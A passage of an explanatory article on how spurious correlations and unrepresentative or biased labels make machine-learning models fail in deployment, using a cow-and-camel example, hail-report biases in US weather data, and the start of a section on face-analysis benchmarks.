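# Spurious correlations and unrepresentative training data as causes of failure in deployment

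## What a spurious correlation is and when a dataset is unrepresentative

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the correct answer that helps a model predict on its training examples but fails or reverses in deployment. A dataset is unrepresentative when it has too few examples, or none, of some kind of case that the model will encounter in use. Either fault can produce a model that passes its tests but performs badly once deployed, even if the code has no bugs.

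### Average error and the held-out test

Supervised learning works from examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with a label y, which is the right answer or at least what somebody recorded as the right answer. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes those numbers so that f(x) comes close to y. A loss ℓ measures how close. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, write down the quantity that training tries to make small, the empirical risk:

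(1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

This is the average error over the N training examples, but developers care about the average error on new cases. The training average is a fair estimate of that error only if the same process produces both the training examples and the new cases. Statisticians treat such a process as a probability distribution. The training distribution produces the training examples, the deployment distribution produces the cases the model is used on, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

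Nothing in the formula separates good reasons for an answer from bad ones. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the procedure finds. (Training also tends to favour features that are easy to learn.)

The standard safeguard is a held-out test, in which developers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished model on it. If no test answers leak into the training data, this catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. It cannot catch a model that relies on a spurious correlation present throughout the dataset, because a random split leaves the same correlation in both the training and test data.

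### Cows and camels

The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Bell and Wang trace it to a 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues, by way of a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 photographs of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A model might learn a rule that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. This rule gets 950 of the 1,000 right. Another rule uses the animal's shape. It gets only 90% right because some animals stand at odd angles or behind fences, but it is equally accurate on any background. Training favors the background rule because its average error is 5% rather than 10%. The developers' held-out test also shows 95% accuracy, so it doesn't alert them that the model relies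 on the background.

| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, from the same source | 95% | 90% |
| Cows on sand only | 0% | 90% |
| Background and animal independent | 50% | 90% |

More photographs from the same source would not help. With a million of them, the background rule would still score 95% and the shape rule 90%, and the developers would only know both figures more precisely.

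In this collection, a model that only has to choose between "cow" and "camel" would gain no accuracy by combining the animal's shape with the background, rather than using the background alone. Grass is 19 times as common behind a cow as behind a camel (95% against 5%), whereas a cow-like shape reading is only 9 times as common for a cow as for a camel (90% against 10%). If the two cues go wrong independently, then whenever they conflict the background is more likely to be right, by odds of 19 to 9, so the best combined rule gives the same answers as the background rule.

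Let p be the share of photographs in deployment that show each animal against its usual background. The background rule's accuracy is then p, which developers rarely know in advance. The rule beats the shape rule whenever p is above 90%, so a developer who could be sure that p would stay at 95% would be right to keep the background rule.

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. The correlation between cows and grass comes from how farmers keep cows, but other correlations, called dataset artefacts, come only from how people collected, labelled or processed the data. For example, if one photographer took all the camel pictures with a camera that prints the date in the corner, the date stamp predicts "camel" perfectly.

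Hu and colleagues ran a test similar to the cow example on real images. From CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, they took 9,600 pictures, half of men and half of women, with four hair colours in equal numbers. They trained six standard networks to tell men from women on a subset in which hair colour was correlated with gender. The networks averaged 99.13% accuracy on held-out images with the same correlation, but 28.34% on images with a different one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The held-out scores also did not help in choosing between networks. DenseNet121 had the highest held-out score (99.80%) but came fifth of six on the images with a different correlation, while Vgg11 had the lowest (98.70%) and came second. Because the researchers created the correlation deliberately, the size of the drop does not show how much accuracy would fall with ordinary data. They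 also acknowledge earlier work in which networks with better held-out scores did better on new data too.

### Scores and tests that show more than the average

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, groups examples by both label and spurious attribute. For the animals, this gives four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. The measure is limited in practice because someone must have thought to record the background, and because developers who hold out a fifth of the collection will have only about five cows on sand to test with.

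Medical studies more often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If "cow" is the positive answer, the background rule has an AUC of 0.95 on the whole collection, but only 0.5 among the photographs on sand, because it gives every animal there the same score. AUC does not depend on how common positives are, because it compares one positive case with one negative. This makes it convenient for comparing hospitals with different rates of disease, but a high AUC does not guarantee that any particular cut-off will work well.

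Developers can also change the test data. External validation uses data from a place, time or source that supplied no training data. It has the advantage of requiring no theory about what might be wrong, but it helps only if the new data differ from the training data in a way that exposes the weakness. The background rule would score 95% again on a second collection of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. A stress test checks for one named weakness, for instance by pasting a cow from a meadow photo onto sand and checking that the model still labels it "cow".

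### Kinds of distribution shift

Textbooks sort distribution shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, how often each input appears changes, but the chance of each label given the input stays the same. In label shift, how often each label appears changes, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same input now has a different correct label.

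The background rule stays accurate under some of these shifts. With the background as the only input, covariate shift occurs if 80% of the photographs now show grass instead of half, while 95% of the grass pictures still show cows and 95% of the sand pictures still show camels. The rule still scores 95%. Label shift occurs if there are now 900 camels and 100 cows, each with its usual mix of backgrounds. The score is again 95%, but a prediction of "cow" is right only 68% of the time, because the rule gives that label to 95 cows and 45 camels. The same arithmetic applies to tests for rare diseases. The rule's accuracy collapses only when the link between background and animal changes.

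The same shift can count as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what one treats as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, a move to a country with sandy pastures is covariate shift, because it changes which photographs turn up but not the correct label for a cow on sand. If the input is only the background, the move is concept shift, because sand used to indicate "camel" and no longer does. Hu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by splitting the features into relevant and irrelevant ones, and asking whether the irrelevant ones change in frequency or in their link to the label. In a second version of their face experiment, they trained the networks on people with black or blond hair and tested them only on people with other hair colours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average (from 97.85% to 87.81%), compared with about 71 points when the link to the label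 changed.

### Misleading features, missing cases and wrong labels

"Biased data", the usual explanation for such failures, is too vague to act on. The cow and camel dataset could have quite different problems that need different fixes.

As in the example above, the background may mislead a model even when every label is correct and all four combinations of animal and background are present, because the background predicts the label better than the feature the model was meant to use. Adding more photographs in the same proportions does not weaken this correlation, but adding more cows on sand and camels on grass does.

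A dataset can also be unrepresentative because it lacks cases the model will encounter in deployment. Suppose every camel in the training photographs is a dromedary, which has one hump, and the model will be used in Mongolia, where camels have two. The model could ignore the background entirely and still fail, because no training example showed a two-humped camel. Fixing this requires new photographs of two-humped camels.

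The labels may also be wrong. Suppose a hurried labeller wrote "camel" for every picture with sand and "cow" for every picture with grass. The 50 exceptions would then have the wrong label. On these labels, the background rule would score 100% and the shape rule 86%, so the faulty rule would look better. Adding more pictures labelled the same way would repeat the error. This kind of systematic error is called label bias, and it can occur without carelessness. For example, hail that falls where nobody lives to report it is recorded as no hail.

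Spurious correlations and unrepresentative data are not always distinct problems. If a dataset has no cows on sand and no camels on grass, it can equally be described as missing two groups or as having a perfect correlation between animal and background. It is then impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two features matters.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use a hypothetical example to show why it matters to diagnose the cause of a model's failure. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects the data has too few female cases, so she adds more and retrains, and the results for women improve. Her co-worker has a model that predicts a job applicant's suitability from a CV, and it rates women lower. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels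 were ratings by human assessors, and if the assessors marked women down, the new examples had the same bias as the old ones.

### Suresh and Guttag's account of representation bias

Suresh and Guttag use those two stories to introduce seven sources of harm, arranged by the stage of a project at which each arises. Missing cases fall under representation bias, in which the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then does poorly on that part. This can have several causes. Developers may define the wrong population, for example by using data from Boston to build a model for Indianapolis, or thirty-year-old data from Boston to build a model for Boston today. They may also define the right population but sample it unevenly, for example when the only records of an infection come from people ill enough to need further tests.

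A dataset can also be unrepresentative without any sampling error. Suppose a medical dataset is meant to represent adults aged 18 to 40, 5% of whom are pregnant. A perfectly faithful sample will also be 5% pregnant, and the model will probably be less reliable for those patients because it has few examples of them to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), makes the same point in formal terms. Representation bias can occur even when the training distribution equals the true one, so that there is no selection bias in the statistical sense.

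Averaging errors in the training formula makes this worse. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of pregnant patients and 5% of the others (fictional figures again), for an overall error of 6.25%. Reducing the error for pregnant patients to 5% would lower the average by only 1.25 points, so training puts little weight on that improvement, and a developer who looks only at the average may miss the problem. To be useful, a representative dataset must therefore cover the cases of the intended use well enough to train and test a model on each important kind. A small group may have to make up far more of the dataset than its natural share.

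Suresh and Guttag give ImageNet as a real example. It is a collection of 1.2 million labelled images meant to represent natural images in general, but about 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 test by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

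Wrong labels are a form of measurement bias, which occurs when a recorded feature or label is a poor substitute for the thing of interest, or a worse substitute for some groups than for others. For example, arrests are a poor measure of crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Suresh and Guttag show why the remedy for one bias does not fix another. In their notation, s is the step that draws a sample from the population, r turns real characteristics into recorded features, and t turns real outcomes into recorded labels. Collecting more data changes s, which can correct representation bias if r and t are sound, but it does not correct a fault in t.

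The other entries on the list lie further from the data themselves:

- historical bias: an accurate record of the world still leads to harmful results
- aggregation bias: one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things
- learning bias: the choice of training objective widens the gaps between groups
- evaluation bias: the benchmark does not resemble the people the model will serve
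- deployment bias: people use a model for something other than its purpose

Suresh and Guttag say that their seven categories overlap. None of the seven quite describes the misleading background in the cow and camel example. Their framework is more useful for examining who is missing from the data and what the labels mean than for explaining why a model relies on one feature rather than another.

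### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect cause and effect. It arises by coincidence or because of a confounder, a variable linked to both of the correlated variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this as one of the most general definitions and applies it to photographs of birds. A bird's characteristics affect both where it lives and what people call it, so its surroundings and its name are correlated although neither causes the other.

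Machine-learning researchers rarely define spurious correlations causally. Bell and Wang found a causal definition in only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation holds in new data. Researchers also objected to correlations because they were irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80) or unlike anything a human would use (53), and many papers combined several of these criteria. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and test data, and as spurious if it varies between them. It offers this definition as an alternative for the usual case where nobody can specify in detail how the data were generated.

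Bell and Wang give an example in which the two meanings conflict. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide, although floodlights on a harbour would not move the water. The correlation is therefore spurious by the causal test. It still passes the stability test, and a forecaster with only a light meter could make reasonable use of it. Under a strict reading of the stability definition, it would count as causal, which seems a stretch. A correlation can also be causal but unstable. Drought causes poor harvests, but a model that learned this on unirrigated land will make errors in a district with good canals.

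Someone who wants to know whether a model will fail in deployment needs the stability meaning, because a correlation can be harmless without a causal explanation, like the tide forecaster's light meter, and can mislead a model despite having a sound one. But no correlation is stable everywhere, and Bell and Wang fairly criticize researchers for rarely saying across which settings they expect one to hold. A correlation may hold in another city but not on another continent. Grass is a reliable clue to cows if the model will only ever sort pictures from the original source. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends partly on the model's intended use, so the training data alone can't settle the question.

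### The horse and the tanks

Two older stories come up constantly in discussions of shortcuts. One of them is very well documented and the other probably never happened.

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, appeared to read, count and do sums, answering by tapping a hoof. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports that on number cards the horse was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. As long as the questioner knew the answer, more demonstrations would have seemed to confirm the horse's talent, much as a held-out test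 seems to confirm the background rule. Pfungst also describes an earlier round in which the blinders were too small, and he could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had seen anyone. The horse's owner counted such trials as "not seen", which made it look as though Hans needed no visual cue.

The tank story has no documentation like this. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It does perfectly on held-out photographs but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the published versions, finds that they disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in cloud or sun, and that their dates range from the early days of neural networks to the Gulf War of 1991. No version can be traced to a primary source. Hubert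 and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend in one of the earliest printed versions, in 1992, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their paper mentions no such failure, and their image processing seems to have removed overall brightness anyway. The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalls suggesting after a talk some fifty years ago that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay accepts that dataset bias is real, but argues that the tank story exaggerates it and that people should cite genuine cases instead.

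## Hail reports that follow where people live

The main record of hail in the United States is a list of sightings reported to the National Weather Service. Researchers train hail-forecasting models on this list. Hail that falls on empty land at night often goes unreported, which biases the training labels.

### How a hailstorm enters the record

Hail reports come from people who find hail on the ground during or after a storm, measure the stones or guess their size, and tell the local Weather Service office. These observers include volunteer spotters, storm chasers, local officials and members of the public. The reports go into a database at the Storm Prediction Center, the national forecasting centre for severe thunderstorms. In *The Characteristics of United States Hail Reports*, Allen and Tippett (2015) studied 266,282 entries in the database from 1955 to 2014, nearly all the reports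 of hail at least 0.75 inches (1.9 cm) across.

After issuing a severe thunderstorm warning, forecasters check whether severe weather followed. Reports are easier to find in a town than on a ranch. One report of large enough hail confirms the warning, so staff may also stop looking after the first.

The database has no entries for "no hail", so anyone who trains a model has to supply those cases, usually by assuming that a storm without a report had no severe hail. That assumption is reasonable over Dallas in the afternoon but poor over the Nevada desert, where few people are around to report hail.

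### Towns, roads, offices and rules

On Allen and Tippett's maps, reports from 1965 to 1974 cluster around Kansas City, Oklahoma City and Wichita. In later decades Dallas-Fort Worth, San Antonio, St Louis and Denver stand out too. In the Texas Panhandle the reports follow highways as well as towns, and earlier work by Allen and others found that this clustering had little to do with the weather. Reports are also sparser in the Appalachians than to the north and south of them, although storm conditions seem to be similar in all three areas. (Allen and Tippett caution that the weather data behind that comparison are unreliable over mountains.)

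Some patterns in hail reports come from the offices that collect them. In the area served by the office in Shreveport, Louisiana, reports rose to Oklahoma's level between 1985 and 1994, then fell much lower over the next two decades. Changes in the storms themselves are unlikely to have caused this rise and fall.

Reports also became more frequent over time, with about 76% coming from the last 20 of the 60 years. The steepest growth began in the early 1990s, when the Weather Service was installing a new network of Doppler radars. Allen and Tippett think better radar coverage made forecasters keener to confirm their warnings. They cite a tenfold rise in reports of severe hail between 1979 and 2012 that has little meteorological explanation.

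One partial remedy is to count hail days instead of reports. Allen and Tippett divide the country into squares of 80 by 80 km and count each square at most once a day. The highest value on their smoothed map then falls from 32 reports a year to 8 hail days a year, and the national upward trend since about 1990 disappears. This method corrects for many people reporting the same storm, but not for storms that nobody reports, because a square with no reports still counts as having no hail.

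In 2010 the Weather Service raised the minimum size for severe hail from 0.75 inches to 1 inch. Allen and Tippett compared the five years before the change with the five years after and found that days with reports of smaller hail fell by between a half and two-thirds, while days with reports of hail of an inch or more became much more common. The change might have reduced reports of smaller stones, but reports of larger ones should have stayed about the same if observers had kept measuring as before. Allen and Tippett doubt that the hail itself grew. The more likely explanation is that people began to record stones as a quarter or half an inch larger than before, possibly so that the reports would still confirm warnings. For a model trained on data from before 2010 and used afterwards, this is concept shift, because the same storm now gets a different label.

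Tornado reports have a similar bias: they are more frequent near cities and along roads. Potvin and colleagues mapped them in a 2019 paper on correcting the US tornado database. Some researchers have adjusted tornado counts for population density. Allen and Tippett argue that this would not be enough for hail, because highways, storm chasers and the habits of particular offices also affect hail reports.

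### The expected effect on a model

McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2022), in *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, use the hail and tornado maps to warn about machine learning. They write that population bias in the reports "might" lead a model to forecast hail and tornadoes too often in cities and too rarely in the countryside. They infer this possibility from the data and describe no experiment that compares a hail model's errors in town and country, though people sometimes repeat the claim as if someone had measured the effect in a working model.

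They do cite measured errors for a related problem, in a model that forecast sunlight at sites across Oklahoma. Its errors were larger in the state's Panhandle than in central Oklahoma because the training data included little Panhandle weather. That shortage could be fixed with more data from the Panhandle, unlike the gaps in the hail reports.

### The chance of hail times the chance of a report

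A short calculation shows how the bias could enter a model. Suppose that nobody reports hail that didn't fall. A report then requires two things: hail has to fall, and somebody has to report it. For any place and any kind of storm,

chance of a report = chance of hail × chance that someone reports hail that has fallen

A model trained on reports learns the left-hand side. Its users want the first term on the right.

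Suppose hail falls on 10% of storm days in both a city and the countryside around it, and people report it 80% of the time in the city and 20% of the time in the countryside. People would then report hail on 8% of storm days in the city and 2% in the countryside, and a model that fits the reports perfectly would predict those rates.

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the days. In the city, the fitted model predicts 0.08. Its squared error is 0.92², or 0.8464, on the 8% of days with a report and 0.08², or 0.0064, on the other 92%, which averages to 0.0736. The same calculation for the countryside gives 0.0196, and the average of the two, 0.0466, is the overall error. The table compares this error with those of a model that predicts the true chance of hail and a model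 that predicts 5% everywhere.

| Prediction | Error on held-out reports | Error on actual hail |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in the city, 2% in the countryside | 0.0466 | 0.0934 |
| 10% in both | 0.0500 | 0.0900 |
| 5% in both | 0.0475 | 0.0925 |

Of the three models, the one that predicts the true probabilities scores worst on held-out reports and best on actual hail. A developer who can test only on reports would reject the best model.

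Other common measures are misleading in the same way. On held-out reports, the model that predicts 8% or 2% has an AUC of about 0.66, which suggests some skill at telling hail days from other days. On actual hail, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The model is also perfectly calibrated on the reports, meaning that hail is reported on exactly 8% of the days when it predicts 8%.

The calculation also qualifies the warning about over-predicting urban hail, because the model's forecast for the city is too low as well, at 8% instead of 10%. The model overstates the city's risk only relative to the countryside's. For a model to over-predict city hail outright, some of the reports would have to be false or exaggerated, as the reports of inch-sized stones after 2010 may have been.

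The model can distinguish the city from the countryside only if some input differs between them. Coordinates or population density would separate them directly, and elevation or typical humidity might do so indirectly. Without any such input, the forecast that best fits the reports is the 5% in the last row of the table, which is still wrong by half but is the same for both places.

Whether the link between cities and hail reports is spurious depends on the use. An office that wants to know how many calls to expect should prefer the 8% and 2% figures, but a farmer deciding whether to cover a crop should not, because the farmer needs the chance of hail, whether or not anyone reports it.

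### Training on reports and training on radar

Researchers have tested the effect of hail labels with the Warn-on-Forecast System, which is experimental and run by the US National Severe Storms Laboratory. It runs a group of slightly different simulations of the same weather, takes in new radar and satellite data every 15 minutes, and forecasts individual storms up to six hours ahead. Its output doesn't include a probability of severe hail, so researchers train a second model to estimate that probability from the output.

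*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) trained three types of model on forecasts from 2017 to 2019 to predict which simulated storm tracks would contain a report of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. The paper describes the reports as error-prone but the best database available for separate hazards. It also notes that a simulated track may be slightly out of place, so that a genuine report falls just outside it and the track gets the wrong label. For hail, the predicted probabilities were fairly reliable up to 50%, but like the 8% and 2% in the example, they were probabilities of a report rather than of hail itself.

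In *Assessing the Impact of Biased Target Variables on Machine Learning Models of Severe Hail*, Flora, Skinner and colleagues (2025) compared reports with a second kind of label, the maximum estimated size of hail (MESH), which a formula computes from radar data. Radar can record a storm even when nobody is awake or nearby to report it. Raindrops and hailstones both reflect radar waves, but a strong echo high in a storm, where the air is cold enough for hail to grow, suggests large stones. The formula adds up the echo strength at different heights, giving more weight to the heights where hail grows.

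The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested every model on both kinds. All the models scored better when tested on MESH, whichever label they had learned from. For each kind of test, though, the best model was the one trained on the same kind of label. Together these two results put the four combinations in order, from best score to worst:

1. trained on MESH, tested on MESH
2. trained on reports, tested on MESH
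3. trained on reports, tested on reports
4. trained on MESH, tested on reports

Although the model was trained on reports, it does better against radar estimates than against more reports. Flora, Skinner and colleagues attribute this to unreported hail at night. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model forecasts hail from 100 night-time storms, 40 of them produce it, and people report only 5. The model would have 95 false alarms when tested on reports, but only 60 when tested on a complete record. MESH captures more of the night-time hail than reports do, so some forecasts that looked like false alarms match a radar estimate of hail.

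The model trained on reports evidently still forecast a good deal of hail at night, although its training labels often missed nighttime hail. It did not fully copy this bias, perhaps because its inputs contained much more information about the storms than about how likely people were to be awake to see them.

Higher scores on MESH don't prove that MESH is the better record of hail. Flora, Skinner and colleagues attribute them to MESH agreeing more closely with the forecasting system in space and time. This may be partly because both draw on radar. If the radar exaggerates a storm, the simulation and the label could both be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would count as a success. The researchers say it is still unclear which label leads to better predictions of actual hail. Combining the two labels did not help significantly, possibly because their errors have different causes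 and don't cancel out.

In practice, which model scores better depends on the label used for testing. A weather service that grades its forecasts against reports would find that a model trained on MESH does worse than one trained on reports, even if the MESH model were better at forecasting hail. The study's abstract compares labels and highlights night-time events but doesn't give separate errors for cities and countryside, so it doesn't settle whether the models under-predict rural hail as McGovern and colleagues expected.

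Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, still trained and tested their models on storm reports, using forecasts from 108 days between 2019 and 2023. They list this as a limitation and recommend further work on whether the biases show up in the predictions. Their design makes under-reporting by region or by hour a more plausible source of bias than differences in reporting between a city and a nearby village. The models use 21 forecast variables that describe storms and the air around them, and include neither coordinates nor population. The forecast area also moves from one case to the next, so a position on the grid doesn't correspond to a fixed place. A city and the farms next to it have much the same weather, so the models would have difficulty distinguishing them. They might more easily distinguish the Great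 Plains from the Southeast, or day from night, because the air differs.

Their labels blur the contrast further because they mark every point within 36 km of a report as having had severe weather. One report from a town therefore covers about 4,000 square kilometres. Radii of 9 and 18 km had produced models with little or no skill. The larger radius extends a town's reports to the surrounding farmland, but it doesn't make up for missing reports in a district with no town.

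### Why radar is no clean truth either

MESH also has known errors. McGovern and colleagues note that radar-based hail estimates tend to predict too much hail. Greco, Sherwood and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bayesian Inference of Severe Hail in Australia* that radar alone can't reliably separate severe hail from smaller hail or heavy rain. Analysts usually count any storm above a chosen MESH cut-off as severe hail. In Australia, where severe hail means stones larger than 2 cm, the usual cut-offs are between 21 and 32 mm of estimated size. Greco and colleagues calculate that the probability of severe hail is about 4% to 16% when MESH is 21 mm, and about 11% to 39% when it is 32 mm. If they are right, most storms just above either cut-off are wrongly labelled as severe hail.

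Radar labels still depend partly on human reports, because analysts often choose the cut-off by comparing radar estimates with those reports. A bias towards cities in the reports can therefore affect the radar labels too.

McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences*, point out that radar coverage near the ground is also poor in many counties in the southeastern United States, so a tornado model built on the national network could miss tornadoes there. They sort biases in Earth-science data by origin, and one category is institutional habits. For example, forecasters have declared the formation of tropical cyclones more often in daylight, perhaps because they rely on satellite pictures taken in visible light. People decide where to put satellites and radars and what to count as an event, so the data can be biased even when the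 instruments record continuously.

### Taking the "no hail" cases from populated areas

In *Severe-hail detection with C-band dual-polarisation radars using convolutional neural networks*, Forcadell, Augros and colleagues (2024) set out to detect severe hail (at least 2 cm) in France from radar images. They tried to make the labels cleaner by being selective about storms without reports. For positive cases, they started with 3,348 reports from a European database whose entries are checked. They discarded reports that matched no visible storm and merged those within 10 km and 5 minutes of each other, which left 1,169.

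The researchers took negative cases, meaning rain or small hail, only from strong storms over areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre. They also excluded any case that fell inside a 120 by 120 km square around a hail report made within an hour before or after. They used all their hail reports for this exclusion, including those from a phone app whose size estimates they didn't trust enough for positive cases.

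In the earlier example, hail falls and goes unreported on 2% of storm days in the city, and 92% of storm days there have no report. The chance that it hailed on a day with no report is therefore 2/92, or about 2%. In the countryside it is 8/98, or about 8%. If negative cases came from both places, 10/190 of them, or about 5%, would have wrong labels. Taking them only from the city would cut that share by more than half.

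The selection could, however, create a new correlation. Every negative case comes from a densely populated area, while a positive case can come from anywhere that somebody reported hail. If the radar images contain traces of location, such as the blurring that comes with distance from the radar, a model could learn that storms over cities are less likely to bring severe hail, which is the opposite of the original bias. The effect may be small, since most reports also come from where people live. Taking negative cases from the whole country might have made the positive and negative cases differ more.

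The distance rule could matter too. A negative case must be well away from any reported hail, whereas a positive case may come from an afternoon with many hailstorms nearby. The researchers prepared images 60 km wide and trained the network on 30 km windows, which are large enough to include neighbouring storms. The network might learn to recognise an outbreak instead of the storm that drops the hail. It would then do poorly on a harmless storm close to a severe one, and the rule excludes many such storms from the data.

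The network did better than existing radar methods on 1,396 test images, but those methods are a modest standard. Forcadell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on the critical success index, which is correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. If the test images followed the same selection rules as the training images, a good score on them would not rule out either shortcut.

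### Estimating the under-reporting

Greco and colleagues keep the unreliable negatives and estimate how unreliable they are. They divided south-east Queensland into cells of a quarter of a degree and each day into four periods of six hours. For each cell and period they recorded the highest MESH value, the population density and whether anybody reported severe hail. Their model is the earlier multiplication with a formula for each term:

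chance of a report = 1/(1 + exp(−(δ₁f(d) + δ₂))) × 1/(1 + exp(−(μ₁g(m) + μ₂)))

The first factor is the chance that somebody reports hail that has fallen, and depends only on the population density d. The second is the chance that severe hail fell, and depends only on the radar value m. Each factor is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The functions f and g are fixed and only rescale the inputs, which leaves four numbers to estimate. The Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible values for these numbers and uses the data to narrow it. The researchers require δ₁ and μ₁ to be positive, so that the chance that fallen hail is reported rises with population density and the chance of severe hail rises with the radar value.

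The chance of hail and the chance that someone reports it are hard to separate because only their product is visible. A report rate of 2% could mean that hail falls on 10% of storm days and people report a fifth of it, or that it falls on 2% and people report it all. According to Greco and colleagues, the tornado models of Potvin and colleagues had this problem. Those models treated tornadoes as forming at random across the map, so they had nothing like MESH to indicate where one had probably occurred. In the Queensland model, radar provides that information. Among storms with very high MESH, nearly all of which should have produced hail, the share with a report is close to the reporting rate.

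To check this, the researchers simulated two scenarios with the same expected number of reports, one with frequent hail and little reporting and the other with rare hail and much reporting. The model distinguished them in every simulation, although starting it from misleading assumptions sometimes biased its estimates slightly.

They then trained the model on real data from January 2010 to April 2015 and tested it on the hail season from September 2015 to April 2016. They used the ignorance score, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. The model scored 0.0217 on the test season, compared with 0.0388 for a forecast that always gave the average report rate. Hail days in the raw reports cluster around Brisbane and the main highways, but the model's map of expected hail days does not show this pattern.

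This test compares the predicted chance of a report with actual reports. The result supports the model's estimate of that chance, which is the product of the chance of hail and the chance that hail is reported, but it can't confirm that the model separated the two factors correctly.

The division depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that nobody makes false reports. Forcadell and colleagues found that users of the French app sometimes report hail where the radar shows no sign of rain, and the change in American reports after 2010 suggests that people may also exaggerate sizes. The second is that, once severe hail has fallen, the chance of a report doesn't depend on the radar value. But people are surely more likely to report stones the size of tennis balls than stones just over 2 cm. If so, storms with moderate MESH have few reports partly because their hail is less impressive,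 and the model would underestimate how often they produce severe hail. This could explain some of the low probabilities at 21 and 32 mm. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are simplifications and propose ways to relax them.

### A tornado model and a radar image full of noise

Even with perfect labels, a model might not use its inputs as its developers intended. McGovern and colleagues give the example of a deep neural network that Lagerquist and others had trained to predict tornadoes. Chase and McGovern later tested what it had learned by adding random noise to the reflectivity image, which shows the strength of the radar echoes. Forecasters use this image to see a storm's structure, so destroying that structure should have lowered the predicted chance of a tornado. The network still predicted a high probability even when the image was mostly noise. An earlier version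 of the paper, *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021), adds only, in the figure caption, that the predictions did not decrease "as expected".

This stress test revealed a weakness that an average score on real storms could easily miss. McGovern and colleagues class the result as a faulty strategy that the network had learned, but there are less damning explanations. The network may have had other inputs that still pointed to a tornado, in which case ignoring a ruined image was partly right. Noise is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real storms. The test doesn't identify what the network relied on instead, so it gives no reason to attribute the result to the tendency of tornado reports to follow roads and towns. Identifying the cause would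 take a more specific test, such as changing one suspected cue at a time in images of real storms.

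## Face analysis and the people missing from the data

Widely used face datasets of the 2010s contained few dark-skinned women. In 2017, commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. The usual explanation is that the programs were trained on too few examples of these women, a problem Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. This probably accounts for much of the gap, but the companies did not disclose their training data, so the evidence is indirect.

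### Who was in the earlier benchmarks

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began by examining two public benchmarks, which are datasets for testing and comparing programs. IJB-A, released by the US government in 2015, had photographs of 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, had 2,194 people whose pictures were clear enough to label. One of the researchers labelled a picture of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table also shows the new benchmark the researchers then built.

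| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
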